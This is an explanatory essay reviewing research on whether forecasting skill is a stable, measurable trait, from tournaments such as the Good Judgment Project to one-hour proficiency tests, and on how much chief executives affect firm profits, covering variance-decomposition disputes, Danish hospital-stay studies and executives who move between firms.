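In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, began a forecasting tournament among five university-based teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers were members of the Good Judgment Project, which won in all four years. Its volunteers needed a university degree, and they answered questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device before April 2012. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers while a question was open.

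*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. IARPA asked 199 questions over that time, and the average person attempted 121. Their mean Brier score was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who gave every possible answer the same probability. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster would score 0.30 by giving the right answer a 61% chance. Uniform guessing is easy to beat, because anyone who reads the news knows that most governments will survive the next three months.

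The comparison between forecasters is more informative. People chose which questions to answer, so Mellers and colleagues first adjusted the scores for question difficulty. The adjusted scores had an internal consistency of 0.88. Internal consistency is a kind of reliability that measures how well a person's results on some questions agree with their results on others.

Forecasters' scores are this consistent largely because each person answered 121 questions. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a consistency of 0.88 over that many questions implies that lasting differences between forecasters account for only about 6% of the variance in scores on a single question. Easterly and Pennings attribute 8% of the variance in a single year's growth to national leaders. Forecasters may therefore differ no more than leaders do, but their much longer records make the differences easier to measure.

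Even a short record helped predict later accuracy. After the first 25 questions had closed, Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 most accurate forecasters and the 100 least accurate. Forecasters had attempted an average of 15 of those questions. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups' accuracy still differed by an average of 0.54 standard deviations.

Part of this consistency comes from the experiment's design rather than the forecasters. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to work in teams or alone, and to receive training or not, and many stayed in the same condition for both years. But teamwork and training account for only about 12% of the variance in accuracy. Removing their effect would lower the consistency from 0.88 to about 0.86.

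Mellers and colleagues also looked for a general factor. They grouped the questions by region, by format and by how long they stayed open, and scored each person separately on each group. People who did well on one format tended to do well on the others, and the same was true of regions and durations. In each case, a single factor explained a large proportion of the variance. Someone who forecasts Latin American politics well will therefore probably forecast the eurozone well too. Performance carried over between subjects, but the tournament didn't test other activities, since everyone assigned probabilities to questions that someone else had written. The common factor could also be effort, because a person who spends more time on the tournament may do better in every region.

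### What accurate forecasters have in common

Mellers and colleagues gave the forecasters about two hours of tests before they started forecasting, then recorded how they worked. A lower Brier score is better, so a negative correlation between a measure and the Brier score means that forecasters who were higher on that measure were more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score | Share of variance |
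|---|---|---|
| Reasoning test (Raven's matrices) | −0.23 | 5% |
| Political knowledge, second-year test | −0.20 | 4% |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 | 1% |
| Training in probability | −0.17 | 3% |
| Working in a team | −0.30 | 9% |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 | 9% |
| Number of forecasts per question | −0.49 | 24% |

Raven's matrices are a reasoning test in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern. The correlation of −0.23 between test scores and accuracy scores probably understates the importance of reasoning. Neither set of scores is perfectly reliable, and correcting for that strengthens the correlation to about −0.29. Range restriction also weakens the observed correlation. The forecasters got 8.56 of the 12 problems right on average, compared with 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto, so there were few weak reasoners to compare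 with the strong ones.

Reasoning ability also mattered less as the tournament went on. Its correlation with the Brier score weakened from −0.22 on the first 50 questions to −0.10 on the last 50, or from about 5% of the variance to 1%. Mellers and colleagues had predicted that the correlation would weaken if practice could make up for differences in ability. It may also have weakened because later questions depended more on following the news.

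The distinction between foxes and hedgehogs predicted accuracy less well here than in Tetlock's earlier study. People who described themselves as hedgehogs were slightly less accurate, but the correlation was only 0.09, which Mellers and colleagues did not count as significant. They measured thinking style with a single self-report question, and people may misjudge their own style.

Accuracy correlated most strongly with the number of forecasts a person made per question. Someone who revises a forecast a week before a question closes has more information than someone who answered three months earlier. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast, the benefit of frequent updating disappeared, while the other associations remained strong. Accuracy in the tournament therefore partly reflected diligence in following the news rather than foresight.

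An employer can only partly predict who will forecast accurately. Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together had a multiple correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, explaining about 10% of the variance. Adding training, teamwork and work habits raised the correlation to 0.64, or 41% of the variance, but an employer can observe work habits only after hiring someone. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) analysed two seasons of another long-running tournament and also found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. It describes forecasting skill as a stable trait, in line with a growing body of research.

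### Superforecasters

Each year the Good Judgment Project put its superforecasters, the most accurate 2%, into elite teams. In the second year there were five teams of 12, and their averaged forecasts beat those of every other research programme and had already passed the accuracy target IARPA had set for the fourth year. Tetlock and colleagues report that the superforecasters' lead did not shrink from one year to the next, although some of the experts the project consulted had expected it to.

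That result is better than a stable trait alone would predict. If forecasters answer about 60 questions in a year, the figures above imply a reliability of about 0.78, so a group chosen for one good year should lose about a fifth of its lead in the next. Since the superforecasters lost none, something else must have helped them. They had new, very accurate teammates and a flattering title to live up to. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how ordinary forecasters would have done with the same title, or superforecasters without it. Only an experiment that gave the title and the teams to some people at random could separate these effects from skill.

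Superforecasters seem to be less erratic as well as better informed. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a statistical model that divides improvements in accuracy into less bias, less random noise and better information. Reduced noise accounted for more than half the benefit from each of training, teamwork and grouping top forecasters together. The researchers had expected training to work mainly by correcting biases such as overconfidence.

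Much of the project's success came from how it combined forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues attribute an advantage of roughly 10% each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them, and having them work together in teams or markets. They attribute another 35% to better statistical methods of combining the forecasts. These methods gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the average away from 50%. If many people with different information all say 70%, the true probability is probably higher, because each of them lacks evidence that the others have. The superforecasters' answers didn't need this adjustment, because they had already shared most of what they knew. The best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of days, while the individuals whom Mellers and colleagues studied averaged 75%.

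### A one-hour test

A tournament takes months to identify good forecasters. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that takes about an hour. It combines short reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. One task measures denominator neglect, the tendency to prefer a 9 in 100 chance of winning to a 1 in 10 chance because nine is more than one. Another measures whether people change a probability by the right amount when they see new evidence.

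In the forecasting questions, people predict a number, such as the annual change in US food prices in a given month. They give several values that mark out a range, for example one that they think the result has a 25% chance of falling below and another with a 75% chance. The scoring penalises the distance between these values and the result. To compare errors on food prices with errors on, say, house prices, the researchers divide them by how much each series has varied in the past. This also lets them compare people who took the test in different months. Although the test takes an hour, the forecasting score can't be calculated until the results are known.

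The newest version of the paper reports that the test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, up from just over 60% in an earlier version. The 75% most likely refers to differences between people in their average accuracy on other forecasting questions, since luck dominates scores on any single question. In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues describe the pre-registered design. People answered questions in several waves, and the researchers used the second, fourth and sixth waves to predict accuracy in the first and seventh.

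On that reading, the correlation between the test and later accuracy is about 0.87. This is impressive, but the test and the outcome are very similar, since both include forecasts of economic and social statistics a few weeks ahead. It would be harder to predict someone's results in a geopolitical tournament that lasts for years, and harder still to predict their success as a minister or a general.

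The reasoning tasks on their own give a better idea of how well accuracy can be predicted before anyone makes a forecast. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 170 people about 103 minutes of tests and compared the results with their accuracy on 15 forecasting questions. The correlation was −0.71. In a second sample of 1,194 people, who answered 36 questions, it was about −0.67, which corresponds to 45% of the variance. The result therefore replicated, though both samples come from the project that developed the test. The correlation is far higher than the −0.23 for Raven's matrices in the Good Judgment data, probably because the project used many more tests, had fewer highly selected participants, and asked about numbers rather than political events.

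Merkle and colleagues also worked out how to shorten the testing by choosing each task according to a person's results so far. Their model gives a person's expected score on a task as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(β + αθ))

where θ is the person's proficiency in standard deviations from the average, β is how easy the task is, and α is how sharply it separates people. Suppose that β is 2 and α is 1. An average person should score 0.88 out of 1, someone one standard deviation below average should score 0.73, and someone one standard deviation above should score 0.95. This easy task separates the weak person from the average one by 0.15 but the strong one by only 0.07. The computer therefore starts with the task that reveals most about an average person, estimates θ from the result, and picks the next task to suit. A fixed selection of the most efficient tasks, which took about 17 minutes,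 still correlated at −0.61 with accuracy.

Most of the tasks were more informative about weak forecasters than strong ones, so they are better for ruling people out than for finding the best. The full test also misses some of the best forecasters. Two-thirds of known superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an employer who interviewed only the top quarter of scorers would miss the other third. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, although superforecasters had been the top 2% of a tournament. Either the best tournament forecasters have less of an advantage on these questions, or the questions can't separate people at the top.

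*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* also found that sensitivity to base rates (how often something usually happens) and skill at updating probabilities both predicted forecasting accuracy, even after controlling for traditional measures of general intelligence. So forecasting seems to draw on something more specific than general intelligence, but a statistics course might teach these reasoning skills.

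### Do specialists forecast better?

Tetlock's first study suggested that deep knowledge of a country or subject adds little to the accuracy of forecasts about it. The Good Judgment results are consistent with that, since people who forecast well in one region tended to forecast well in others. But generalists still forecast better when they knew more about politics.

The best-known comparison with professionals comes from the newspaper columnist David Ignatius, who reported from leaked information that superforecasters had beaten intelligence analysts with access to secret material by about 30%. The comparison is hard to check because much of the underlying data remains classified. The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their specialties, in which case the result is weak evidence about how specialists would perform.

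Specialists can have too much faith in their own field. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers forecast whether other laboratories could repeat published experiments. They gave success a probability of at least 75% in 63% of their forecasts about their own area, compared with 51% of their other forecasts. Their mean Brier score was also slightly worse in their own area (0.61 compared with 0.52), though the difference could be due to chance.

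The clearest evidence in favour of specialists comes from forecasts about nuclear weapons. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters how likely various countries were to declare and test a nuclear weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders, including secessions. He counted people as specialists if they had worked on the topic professionally. By 2022 all the outcomes were known. The table gives the scores that Tetlock and colleagues calculated for the forecasters on the 0 to 1 scale, averaged over the three periods. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much smaller the error was than that of a forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of change.

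| Topic | Forecasters | Brier score | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.034 | 56% |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.057 | 25% |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.097 | 24% |
| Borders | Others | 0.092 | 28% |

Nuclear specialists were much more accurate than non-specialists, and they did not achieve this by constantly predicting proliferation. When they put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of building a bomb is better understood than the politics of secession. Nuclear specialists also had a short list of things to check, such as whether a country had an active weapons programme, whether it felt under threat, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it.

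The evidence is thin, however. Only 13 people made forecasts in 1988, 4 of them nuclear specialists, and only 34 in 1997, 11 of them specialists. The statistical test treats 126 combinations of country, year and forecast period as separate observations, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. Specialists who were right about Pakistan could gain credit for it in both surveys and for several forecast periods. The specialists' advantage might well have disappeared if one or two countries had made different choices, although it survived when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also acquired nuclear weapons.

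### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

The same study is one of the few tests of whether anyone can forecast politics decades ahead. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects, since nobody could be expected to name the US president 25 years in advance. Brier scores still got worse the further ahead the forecasts were, by about 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons and 0.005 a year for borders. If the trend continued, border forecasts for just over 50 years ahead would be no better than saying 50% every time.

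Part of this decline occurs because more countries change over a longer period, so there are more events to get wrong. A better comparison is with someone who knew in advance how many changes would occur in each period but not where. At 25 years, that person would have had a Brier score of about 0.105 for nuclear weapons, compared with 0.05 for the specialists, which is less than half as much error. For borders, the figures were about 0.17 and 0.15. The specialists could therefore still say something useful about nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, but not much about borders.

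Forecasters also have to combine risks correctly over time. If an event has a probability *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 1% chance of nuclear war each year means a 63.4% chance of at least one over a century. A forecaster who gives a secession a 20% chance within 5 years should give it 36% within 10 years and 67% within 25, unless she expects the risk to change. Most people raised their estimates for longer periods, but not by enough. The nuclear specialists came closest to the constant-risk formula.

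A single rare event could reverse the ranking of forecasters. In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 10 years at 5% on average, while non-specialists put it at 13%. No weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used by 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the non-specialists (lower is better). We can't tell from a single outcome whether the specialists judged the risk better or were lucky. Strategists are often remembered for how they handled such events, but forecasts of them are the hardest to evaluate.

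### What forecasting leaves out

In the tournaments, IARPA chose the questions. A strategist has to notice which questions are worth asking, which may be harder than answering them. When a forecaster is asked for the probability that Greece's credit rating will fall, someone else has already realised that the rating matters. Tetlock thinks that political experts are better at finding such questions than at forecasting. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says they are very good at posing insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options. A test of forecasting alone could therefore rank a good strategist too low.

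Strategists also have to act on their forecasts, but the Brier score treats errors of the same size alike, whatever their consequences. Suppose that failing to prepare for an attack would do 99 times as much harm as preparing for one that never comes. A government should then prepare whenever the chance of attack is above 1%, so it would prepare if its adviser said 2% but not if its adviser said 0.5%. Yet if no attack comes, the Brier scores for those two forecasts differ by less than 0.001, which is too little to affect the advisers' ranking in a tournament. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophic risks, because it penalizes forecasters much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

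Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. Waging Nonviolence's *What if activists could superforecast* (2016) points out that activists who use forecasts to choose their campaigns may alter the events being forecast. If a government hears that a coup is 60% likely and prevents it, the forecast looks wrong even though it was useful. The tournament came closest to this problem with its conditional questions. One asked how likely North Korea was to carry out another nuclear test if a United Nations committee extended its sanctions list, and if it did not. A strategist needs both forecasts to choose between the two policies, but only the forecast for the policy that is adopted can be scored.

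Finally, nobody in a forecasting tournament is trying to make the forecaster fail, whereas a general's opponent may hide his plans, bluff, or change course once he sees what the general expects. Even without that pressure, people struggle to predict what the parties to a conflict will do. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes an experiment in which experts predicted decisions in eight conflicts. A procedure that had them rate how closely past cases resembled the current one raised their accuracy from 32% to 46%.

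In *Judging Judgment* (2010), a reply to Tetlock, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argues that certain formal forecasting models have outperformed both experts and rival models. He cites hundreds of forecasts published before the outcomes were known. He builds such models himself, so he has an interest in the answer. If he is right, some of the ability to foresee what opponents will do comes from a method that other people can learn, rather than from the talent of a few individuals.

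## How much a chief executive changes a firm

Unlike forecasters, chief executives have to act on what they expect, and companies publish the results every year. For half a century, researchers have used those results to estimate how much of a company's success depends on its chief executive. They usually measure success by return on assets (a year's profit divided by the value of everything the company owns) or return on sales.

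### Dividing up the variance in profits

The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor started this line of research in 1972 with a study of 167 US companies' profits from 1946 to 1965. They divided the variance in profits among four causes, starting with the calendar year because a recession hurts nearly every company. They then calculated how much of the remaining variance was explained by industry averages, then by company averages, and finally by the average under each chief executive. They attributed 14.5% of the variance in return on sales to chief executives.

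*Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) lists the US studies that followed. Most put the chief executive's share between 10 and 20%, though a replication with 193 companies found only 8.7%. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) give a typical division of the variance in return on assets: 4% for the year, 12% for the industry, 19% for the company, 13% for the chief executive and 52% unexplained.

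The estimated effect of chief executives depends heavily on whether the analysis accounts for companies or executives first. Suppose two companies each have two chief executives who serve equally long. Profits average 10% and 8% under the first company's executives, and 4% and 2% under the second's. These four figures have a variance of 10, while the company averages, 9% and 3%, have a variance of 9. A researcher who accounts for companies first will therefore attribute 90% of the variance to companies and 10% to executives. Starting with executives would attribute all of it to them, because their averages already include the difference between the companies.

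The same thing happens with real profits. In *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, Quigley and Graffin (2017) attribute 18.0% of the variance to executives when executives are entered into the model last, and 52.8% when they are entered first. The larger figure nearly equals the sum of the shares for industry, company and executive (9.3, 25.8 and 18.0%) in the usual order, with executives last.

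Most researchers enter executives last, because the company existed before they arrived. This is cautious, but it attributes to the company any differences in profit that could be due to either the company or its executives. The first company in the example may own a valuable brand or may have hired two good executives in a row, and its profits would look the same either way.

### The dispute over chance

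Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that these studies give chief executives credit for luck. He replaced the profits of large US companies from 1993 to 2012 with random numbers, leaving the years, industries, companies and executives unchanged. The executives had no effect on the random numbers, but the usual method still attributed 13.3% of the variance to them, compared with 17.7% for real profits. After allowing for uncertainty in the random trials, Fitza concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0% of the variance could clearly be attributed to executives. Carrier Management (2015) reported that most of the performance people attribute to chief executives could be due to chance.

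Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise with nearly the same companies, then tried two other ways of calculating the share.

| Calculation | Executives' share, real profits | Executives' share, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza, executives entered last | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, executives entered last | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| The same, adjusted for overfitting | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

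The effect in the random numbers is overfitting, which grows with the number of averages. Quigley and Graffin's sample has 3,627 executives at 1,399 companies, so using an average for each executive instead of each company adds 2,228 averages. Dividing that by the 20,348 yearly results gives 10.9%, almost exactly what the random trials produced. Fitza's figure is higher mainly because he kept executives who served only one year.

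Fitza subtracted the random share from the real one, which removes too much. Overfitting comes only from noise. The random numbers are all noise, but noise makes up only about 54% of the variance in real profits, by Quigley and Graffin's adjusted figures. The right deduction for their sample is therefore about 6 percentage points, which leaves about 12% of the variance attributable to executives, close to the adjusted figure of 13.0%.

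The multilevel model gives a higher figure because it divides the credit between companies and executives differently. It estimates how widely executives differ, given that each belongs to a company and each company to an industry, instead of calculating a separate average for each executive. If a company has had two executives who each added 3 points to its profits, the usual method attributes the whole gain to the company, because the two executives don't differ from each other. The multilevel model allows for the chance that some companies have had better executives.

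With about 2.6 executives per company, the usual method misses roughly 39% of the variance among executives in this way. Reducing the multilevel estimate of 21.8% by 39% leaves about 13%, so the two calculations agree. The gap between Fitza's 4% and Quigley and Graffin's 22% therefore comes from deducting too much for chance and from disagreeing about who should get credit for a company's average.

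### Luck that lasts as long as the job

Fitza also argued that some luck lasts for most of an executive's time in the job, and Quigley and Graffin admit that their model doesn't account for this. A new chief executive may benefit from a product that her predecessor developed, or, like Mary Barra at General Motors, inherit a recall over faulty ignition switches. Quigley and Graffin reply that such luck should hide good and bad executives about as often as it makes others look good or bad, so its effects should cancel out over a large sample.

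Luck that coincides with executives' terms cancels out of the average effect but adds to the spread, which is what the executives' share measures. If executives' true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, and this luck also has a standard deviation of 3 points, the measured variance will be 18 instead of 9.

A model can mistake luck that lasts several years for an executive's effect, even if the luck doesn't match the executive's term exactly. Suppose executives make no difference, each serves six years, and luck in one year correlates at 0.5 with luck in the next. A model that treats each year's luck as independent would then attribute about 27% of the variance to executives, which is more than the 21.8% in the table.

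In his reply, *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017), Fitza used what he considered more realistic assumptions about chance. The effect of executives was then almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method he used. Berry and Fowler's shuffling test, which also allows for trends that outlast a leader, gave a similar result for most company outcomes.

Hambrick and Quigley argued that the usual method understates chief executives' effect on company performance. In their example, a company earns 4% on its assets for five years, 8% for the next ten under a new chief executive, and 4% for five years after she leaves. The method compares her results with the company's average of 6%, so it credits her with 2 points, although she improved on what she inherited by 4. If her successor had kept profits at 8%, the average would have been 7% and her credit would have fallen to 1 point. The method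 therefore penalises lasting improvements, which a good strategist should produce. It even rates Louis Gerstner, whom many people credit with saving IBM, as a poor chief executive.

Their alternative measures each executive against the company's condition when the executive arrived. It replaces the company's long-run average with its profitability in the two years before the executive started and investors' valuation of it relative to its industry. It also compares the company with the rest of its industry in the same year. Across 830 executives at 315 companies, this raised the executives' share from 16.3% to 38.5%.

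Most of the increase in the executives' share came from the company's share, which fell from 29.8% to 12.1%. Two measurements taken before an executive arrives can't capture everything that makes a company profitable, such as a patent or loyal customers, and whatever they miss tends to be counted as the executive's effect. Overfitting also inflates the executives' share. With 830 executives and 4,866 yearly results, a rough correction lowers it to about 30%. *The “CEO in context” technique revisited* (Keller, Glaum and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a much larger US sample and again found that executives accounted for about a third of the variance, though less in larger companies and over longer terms. This replication makes a chance result unlikely, but it can't show that the method attributes the variance to the right cause.

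Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, added a term to the multilevel model for how one year's performance carries over into the next. They conclude that the very large recent estimates of the CEO effect are spurious, and that Fitza was also wrong to call the effect nearly indistinguishable from chance. This is the most convincing of the studies that divide up the variance in performance, because it accounts for persistent luck directly. It still can't distinguish an executive's effect from luck that begins when she arrives and ends when she leaves.

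Another way to avoid overfitting is to check predictions on data that the model hasn't seen. Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, using 1,245 companies and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years. Adding information about the executive did not substantially improve predictions that already used information about the company, and close to 100 alternative models gave the same result.

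That result weakens the case for choosing a company by its chief executive, but it doesn't prove that executives have no effect. The sample has so few executives per company that more than half of the companies probably had only one, and in those companies nobody can separate the executive's effect from the company's. If the company information included recent profits, it would also reflect much of what the current executive had already done.

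### Industries and countries

The executives' share also varies with how much freedom they have. Lieberson and O'Connor found a much larger effect in soaps and toiletries than in shipbuilding, and generally larger effects in industries that advertise heavily. Executives can change a soap company's brands and marketing in a year, but they can't change a shipyard's docks or order book that quickly. With Hambrick and Quigley's method, the share rises from 28% in industries that give executives little discretion to 42% in those that give them the most.

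Crossland and Hambrick found that chief executives had a far greater effect in US companies than in Japanese ones, which they attributed to cultural differences in individual leeway and tolerance for risk. Quigley and Hambrick found that the effect in the United States rose substantially over 60 years. In a study of the United States and China, Kleindienst, Haj Youssef and colleagues found that the effect on accounting results fell during the global financial crisis and then recovered.

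Executives' abilities are very unlikely to have collapsed and recovered within a few years. A crisis hits every company at once and leaves executives with fewer options, so the same people account for less of the variance in company performance. Because the size of the effect depends on circumstances as well as skill, a larger effect in America is not evidence that American executives differ more in skill than Japanese ones.

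### Executives in hospital

A more direct test is to study companies that lose their chief executive for reasons unrelated to business. Deaths could be used, as they were for heads of government, but few chief executives die in office. *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2012) found deaths in only 0.2% of the yearly records of Danish companies, and these were mostly at older companies with older executives. Hospital stays were more common, at 6.5%.

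Denmark keeps unusually good records for such a study. Companies must file their accounts and name their chief executive, and a national register lists every hospital stay with its length and diagnosis. The state pays for nearly all hospital care, so a chief executive's medical bills don't reduce the company's profits.

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) covered 12,753 companies from 1996 to 2012. It compared each company's results in years when its chief executive went into hospital with its results in other years under the same person, so differences in quality between executives or between companies can't explain the result. A ten-day stay reduced operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average. Investment and asset growth also fell, and financial distress became more likely.

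The damage was greater when the chief executive spent longer in hospital. In the 2012 version, which used fewer companies, operating profit averaged 9.4% of assets with no hospital stay, 9.6% with a stay of one day, 8.3% with five to nine days and 7.7% with 10 to 19 days. These averages compare different companies, so they are less reliable than the main result. But companies whose chief executive stayed one day did no worse than those with no stay, which suggests that ill health does not simply go with badly run companies.

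The length of a hospital stay also understates how long someone is away from work. People who spent four to six days in hospital missed an average of 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for people who were never admitted. The half-point loss therefore probably reflects weeks of absence rather than ten days.

Cause and effect could still run the other way. Executives of thriving companies might hurry back to work, so short stays would coincide with high profits. To address this, Bennedsen and colleagues used how often each diagnosis leads to a long stay nationwide. For example, about a third of stays for tumours lasted at least ten days, compared with 8% of those for kidney, bladder and related conditions. The effect remained, including when they looked only at illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, or only at the deadliest diseases, for which nobody delays treatment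 until business is slow. Profits in one year were unrelated to hospital stays in later years.

The effect was about half as large when other senior managers were hospitalized. The losses were greater in fast-growing companies, in industries with highly educated staff, and where one person held more power, as in family firms and firms without a board. Most of these companies were medium-sized, with sales averaging about $25 million a year in the earlier sample. A multinational with several layers of senior managers might cope better.

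Crossing Wall Street's *Scholars Link Success of Firms To Lives of CEOs* reports that, in a related Danish study, firms' profitability fell by about a fifth in the two years after the death of an executive's child, and by about 15% after the death of a spouse. These executives kept their jobs and presumably their abilities, but they had less attention for the work.

This is good evidence that chief executives are useful, but much weaker evidence that some are better than others, because it compares a working executive with an absent one. The timing also suggests that the effect comes more from management than from strategy. A sound long-term plan should still work if its author is away for a few weeks, whereas unsigned contracts and postponed decisions can hurt the same year's accounts.

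### Executives who change firms

Researchers need executives who have worked at more than one company to separate the effect of the person from that of the company. In *Managing with Style* (2003), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed top managers from one company to another. After allowing for lasting differences between companies, they found that individual managers accounted for a significant part of the remaining variation in investment, borrowing and organisation. Some managers seemed to favour acquisitions or debt wherever they went. Managers with an MBA tended to be more aggressive, and those from older generations more conservative.

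Hambrick and Quigley also report that when an executive had run two companies, their estimated effect on return on assets at one correlated with their effect at the other. Among the studies of chief executives, this comes closest to evidence that performance is portable, since it is harder to explain by one company's brand or one lucky product. Mackey examined 51 companies whose chief executives had led at least two firms, and attributed 29.2% of the variance in profitability to the executives. But executives who get a second company to run, and the companies that appoint them, are unusual.

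The companies also choose whom to hire, which makes any pattern across an executive's two jobs hard to interpret. Bennedsen and colleagues give the example of an executive with a history of heavy borrowing. A board that has already decided to borrow may hire her because she knows how to manage debt. Borrowing will then rise at her second company as it did at her first, even if the board would have borrowed under any executive. Similarly, a company with good prospects may attract an executive with a good record and then do well for reasons unrelated to the executive.

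Fee, Hadlock and Pierce tried to avoid this problem in *Managers with and without Style* (2013) by studying companies whose chief executives left for reasons outside the company's control, such as death or illness. If executives have personal styles, policies should change more than usual after these departures. The study found no such excess. Policies did change more than usual after departures the board had chosen, plausibly because boards often replace an executive in order to change policy.

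The logic is the same as in Jones and Olken's study of national leaders, and their formula gives the size of effect the researchers should expect. Quigley and Graffin's multilevel model implies that executives' effects on return on assets have a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, in a sample where the average return is 4.6%. If effects that large were unrelated from one executive to the next, and each year's luck were independent, a death would roughly triple the variance of the change in average profitability from the five years before it to the five years after. For national leaders, Jones and Olken found that the corresponding variance rose by less than a third.

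Fee, Hadlock and Pierce's result about policies doesn't rule out an effect on profits, since an executive could cut waste without changing how much the company borrows or invests. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that executives transform their companies by imposing a personal strategy. Boards may also replace one executive with another of the same kind, which would keep both policies and profits steadier than they would be under a different kind of executive.

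Bennedsen and colleagues suggest that their hospital study helps to answer the objection, because boards don't choose when an executive falls ill. The study shows that the executive does something the company can't immediately replace, but it can't show that two executives would have made different choices, because each company has the same executive throughout.

How well an executive's experience fits a new firm may explain why some moves succeed and others fail. In *Are Leaders Portable?* (2006), Boris Groysberg, Andrew McLean and Nitin Nohria followed 20 executives who left General Electric, a company famous for training managers, to run or prepare to run other firms. When an executive's experience suited the new company's needs, such as cutting costs or managing rapid growth, the company's shares beat expectations by about 14% a year. When the match was poor, the shares fell short by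 about 40% a year.

With only 20 cases, one or two disasters could account for much of that gap, and a researcher who already knows how a company fared may find it easier to see a mismatch. All 20 executives had also risen to the top of the same demanding company, so they probably differed less in general ability than executives do as a whole. Because of this range restriction, fit will explain a larger share of the differences in their performance. Investors who expect great things of a General Electric executive will also bid up the share price on the day her appointment is announced, so poor returns afterwards may mean only that she was less good than they had hoped.

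*CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence on fit. The researchers recorded how 1,114 chief executives in six countries spent their time, and an algorithm sorted the diaries into two patterns. Executives labelled "leaders" held high-level meetings that brought several departments together, while "managers" mostly met people individually about core functions. Companies that hired leaders performed better, and the improvement took three years to appear.

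Bandiera and colleagues estimate that the gap in productivity arose because some companies that needed a leader had hired a manager, not because leaders are better executives in general. In the simple model of outcomes, this would be an effect of fit rather than of the person. But this conclusion depends on a model of how executives and companies find each other, and nobody assigned executives to companies at random.

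### Strategy, hiring and effort

Chief executives almost certainly affect their companies, and they probably differ in how well they do the job, although by how much is disputed. It is harder to say whether they differ in *strategic* skill, because an executive can raise profits in several other ways.

One way a chief executive can change a firm is by hiring good people. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle compared 2,687 US chief executives with 11,501 other top managers. The other managers' effects were smaller than the chief executives' but still important, and they were larger for managers whom the current chief executive had appointed. Some of what looks like a chief executive's skill at strategy may therefore be skill at recruitment, or the skill of the recruits.

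Chief executives also differ in effort. NBER's *CEOs and Firm Performance*, a summary of research on executives' diaries, reports working weeks of about 20 to nearly 100 hours. Pay and ownership could affect those hours, because a founder who owns half the company has more reason to work late than a salaried successor. Two executives with the same judgement might therefore get quite different results. None of the variance breakdowns separates hours worked from the quality of decisions, and the Danish results show that a company can suffer simply because its executive works less.

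Strategic plans take longer to pay off than cost cuts, so matching executives with later profits might help isolate the effect of strategy. Quigley and Graffin found that the executives' share rose slightly when they used profits from one year later, then fell substantially at two and three years. This drop is weak evidence against long-term effects, because the average executive appears in their data for only 5.6 years. With a three-year delay, more than half of the years matched to a typical executive come after she has left, when her successor is shaping the results. The calculation would also miss a plan that took five years to work.

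To isolate the effect of strategy, a researcher would need to know what each executive planned, which alternatives they rejected, and how well someone else would have carried out the same plan. Company accounts contain none of this. A rise in profits looks the same in the accounts whether a new chief executive entered the right market or kept the old strategy and hired a better head of sales.

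## Generals, captains and the outcomes of battles

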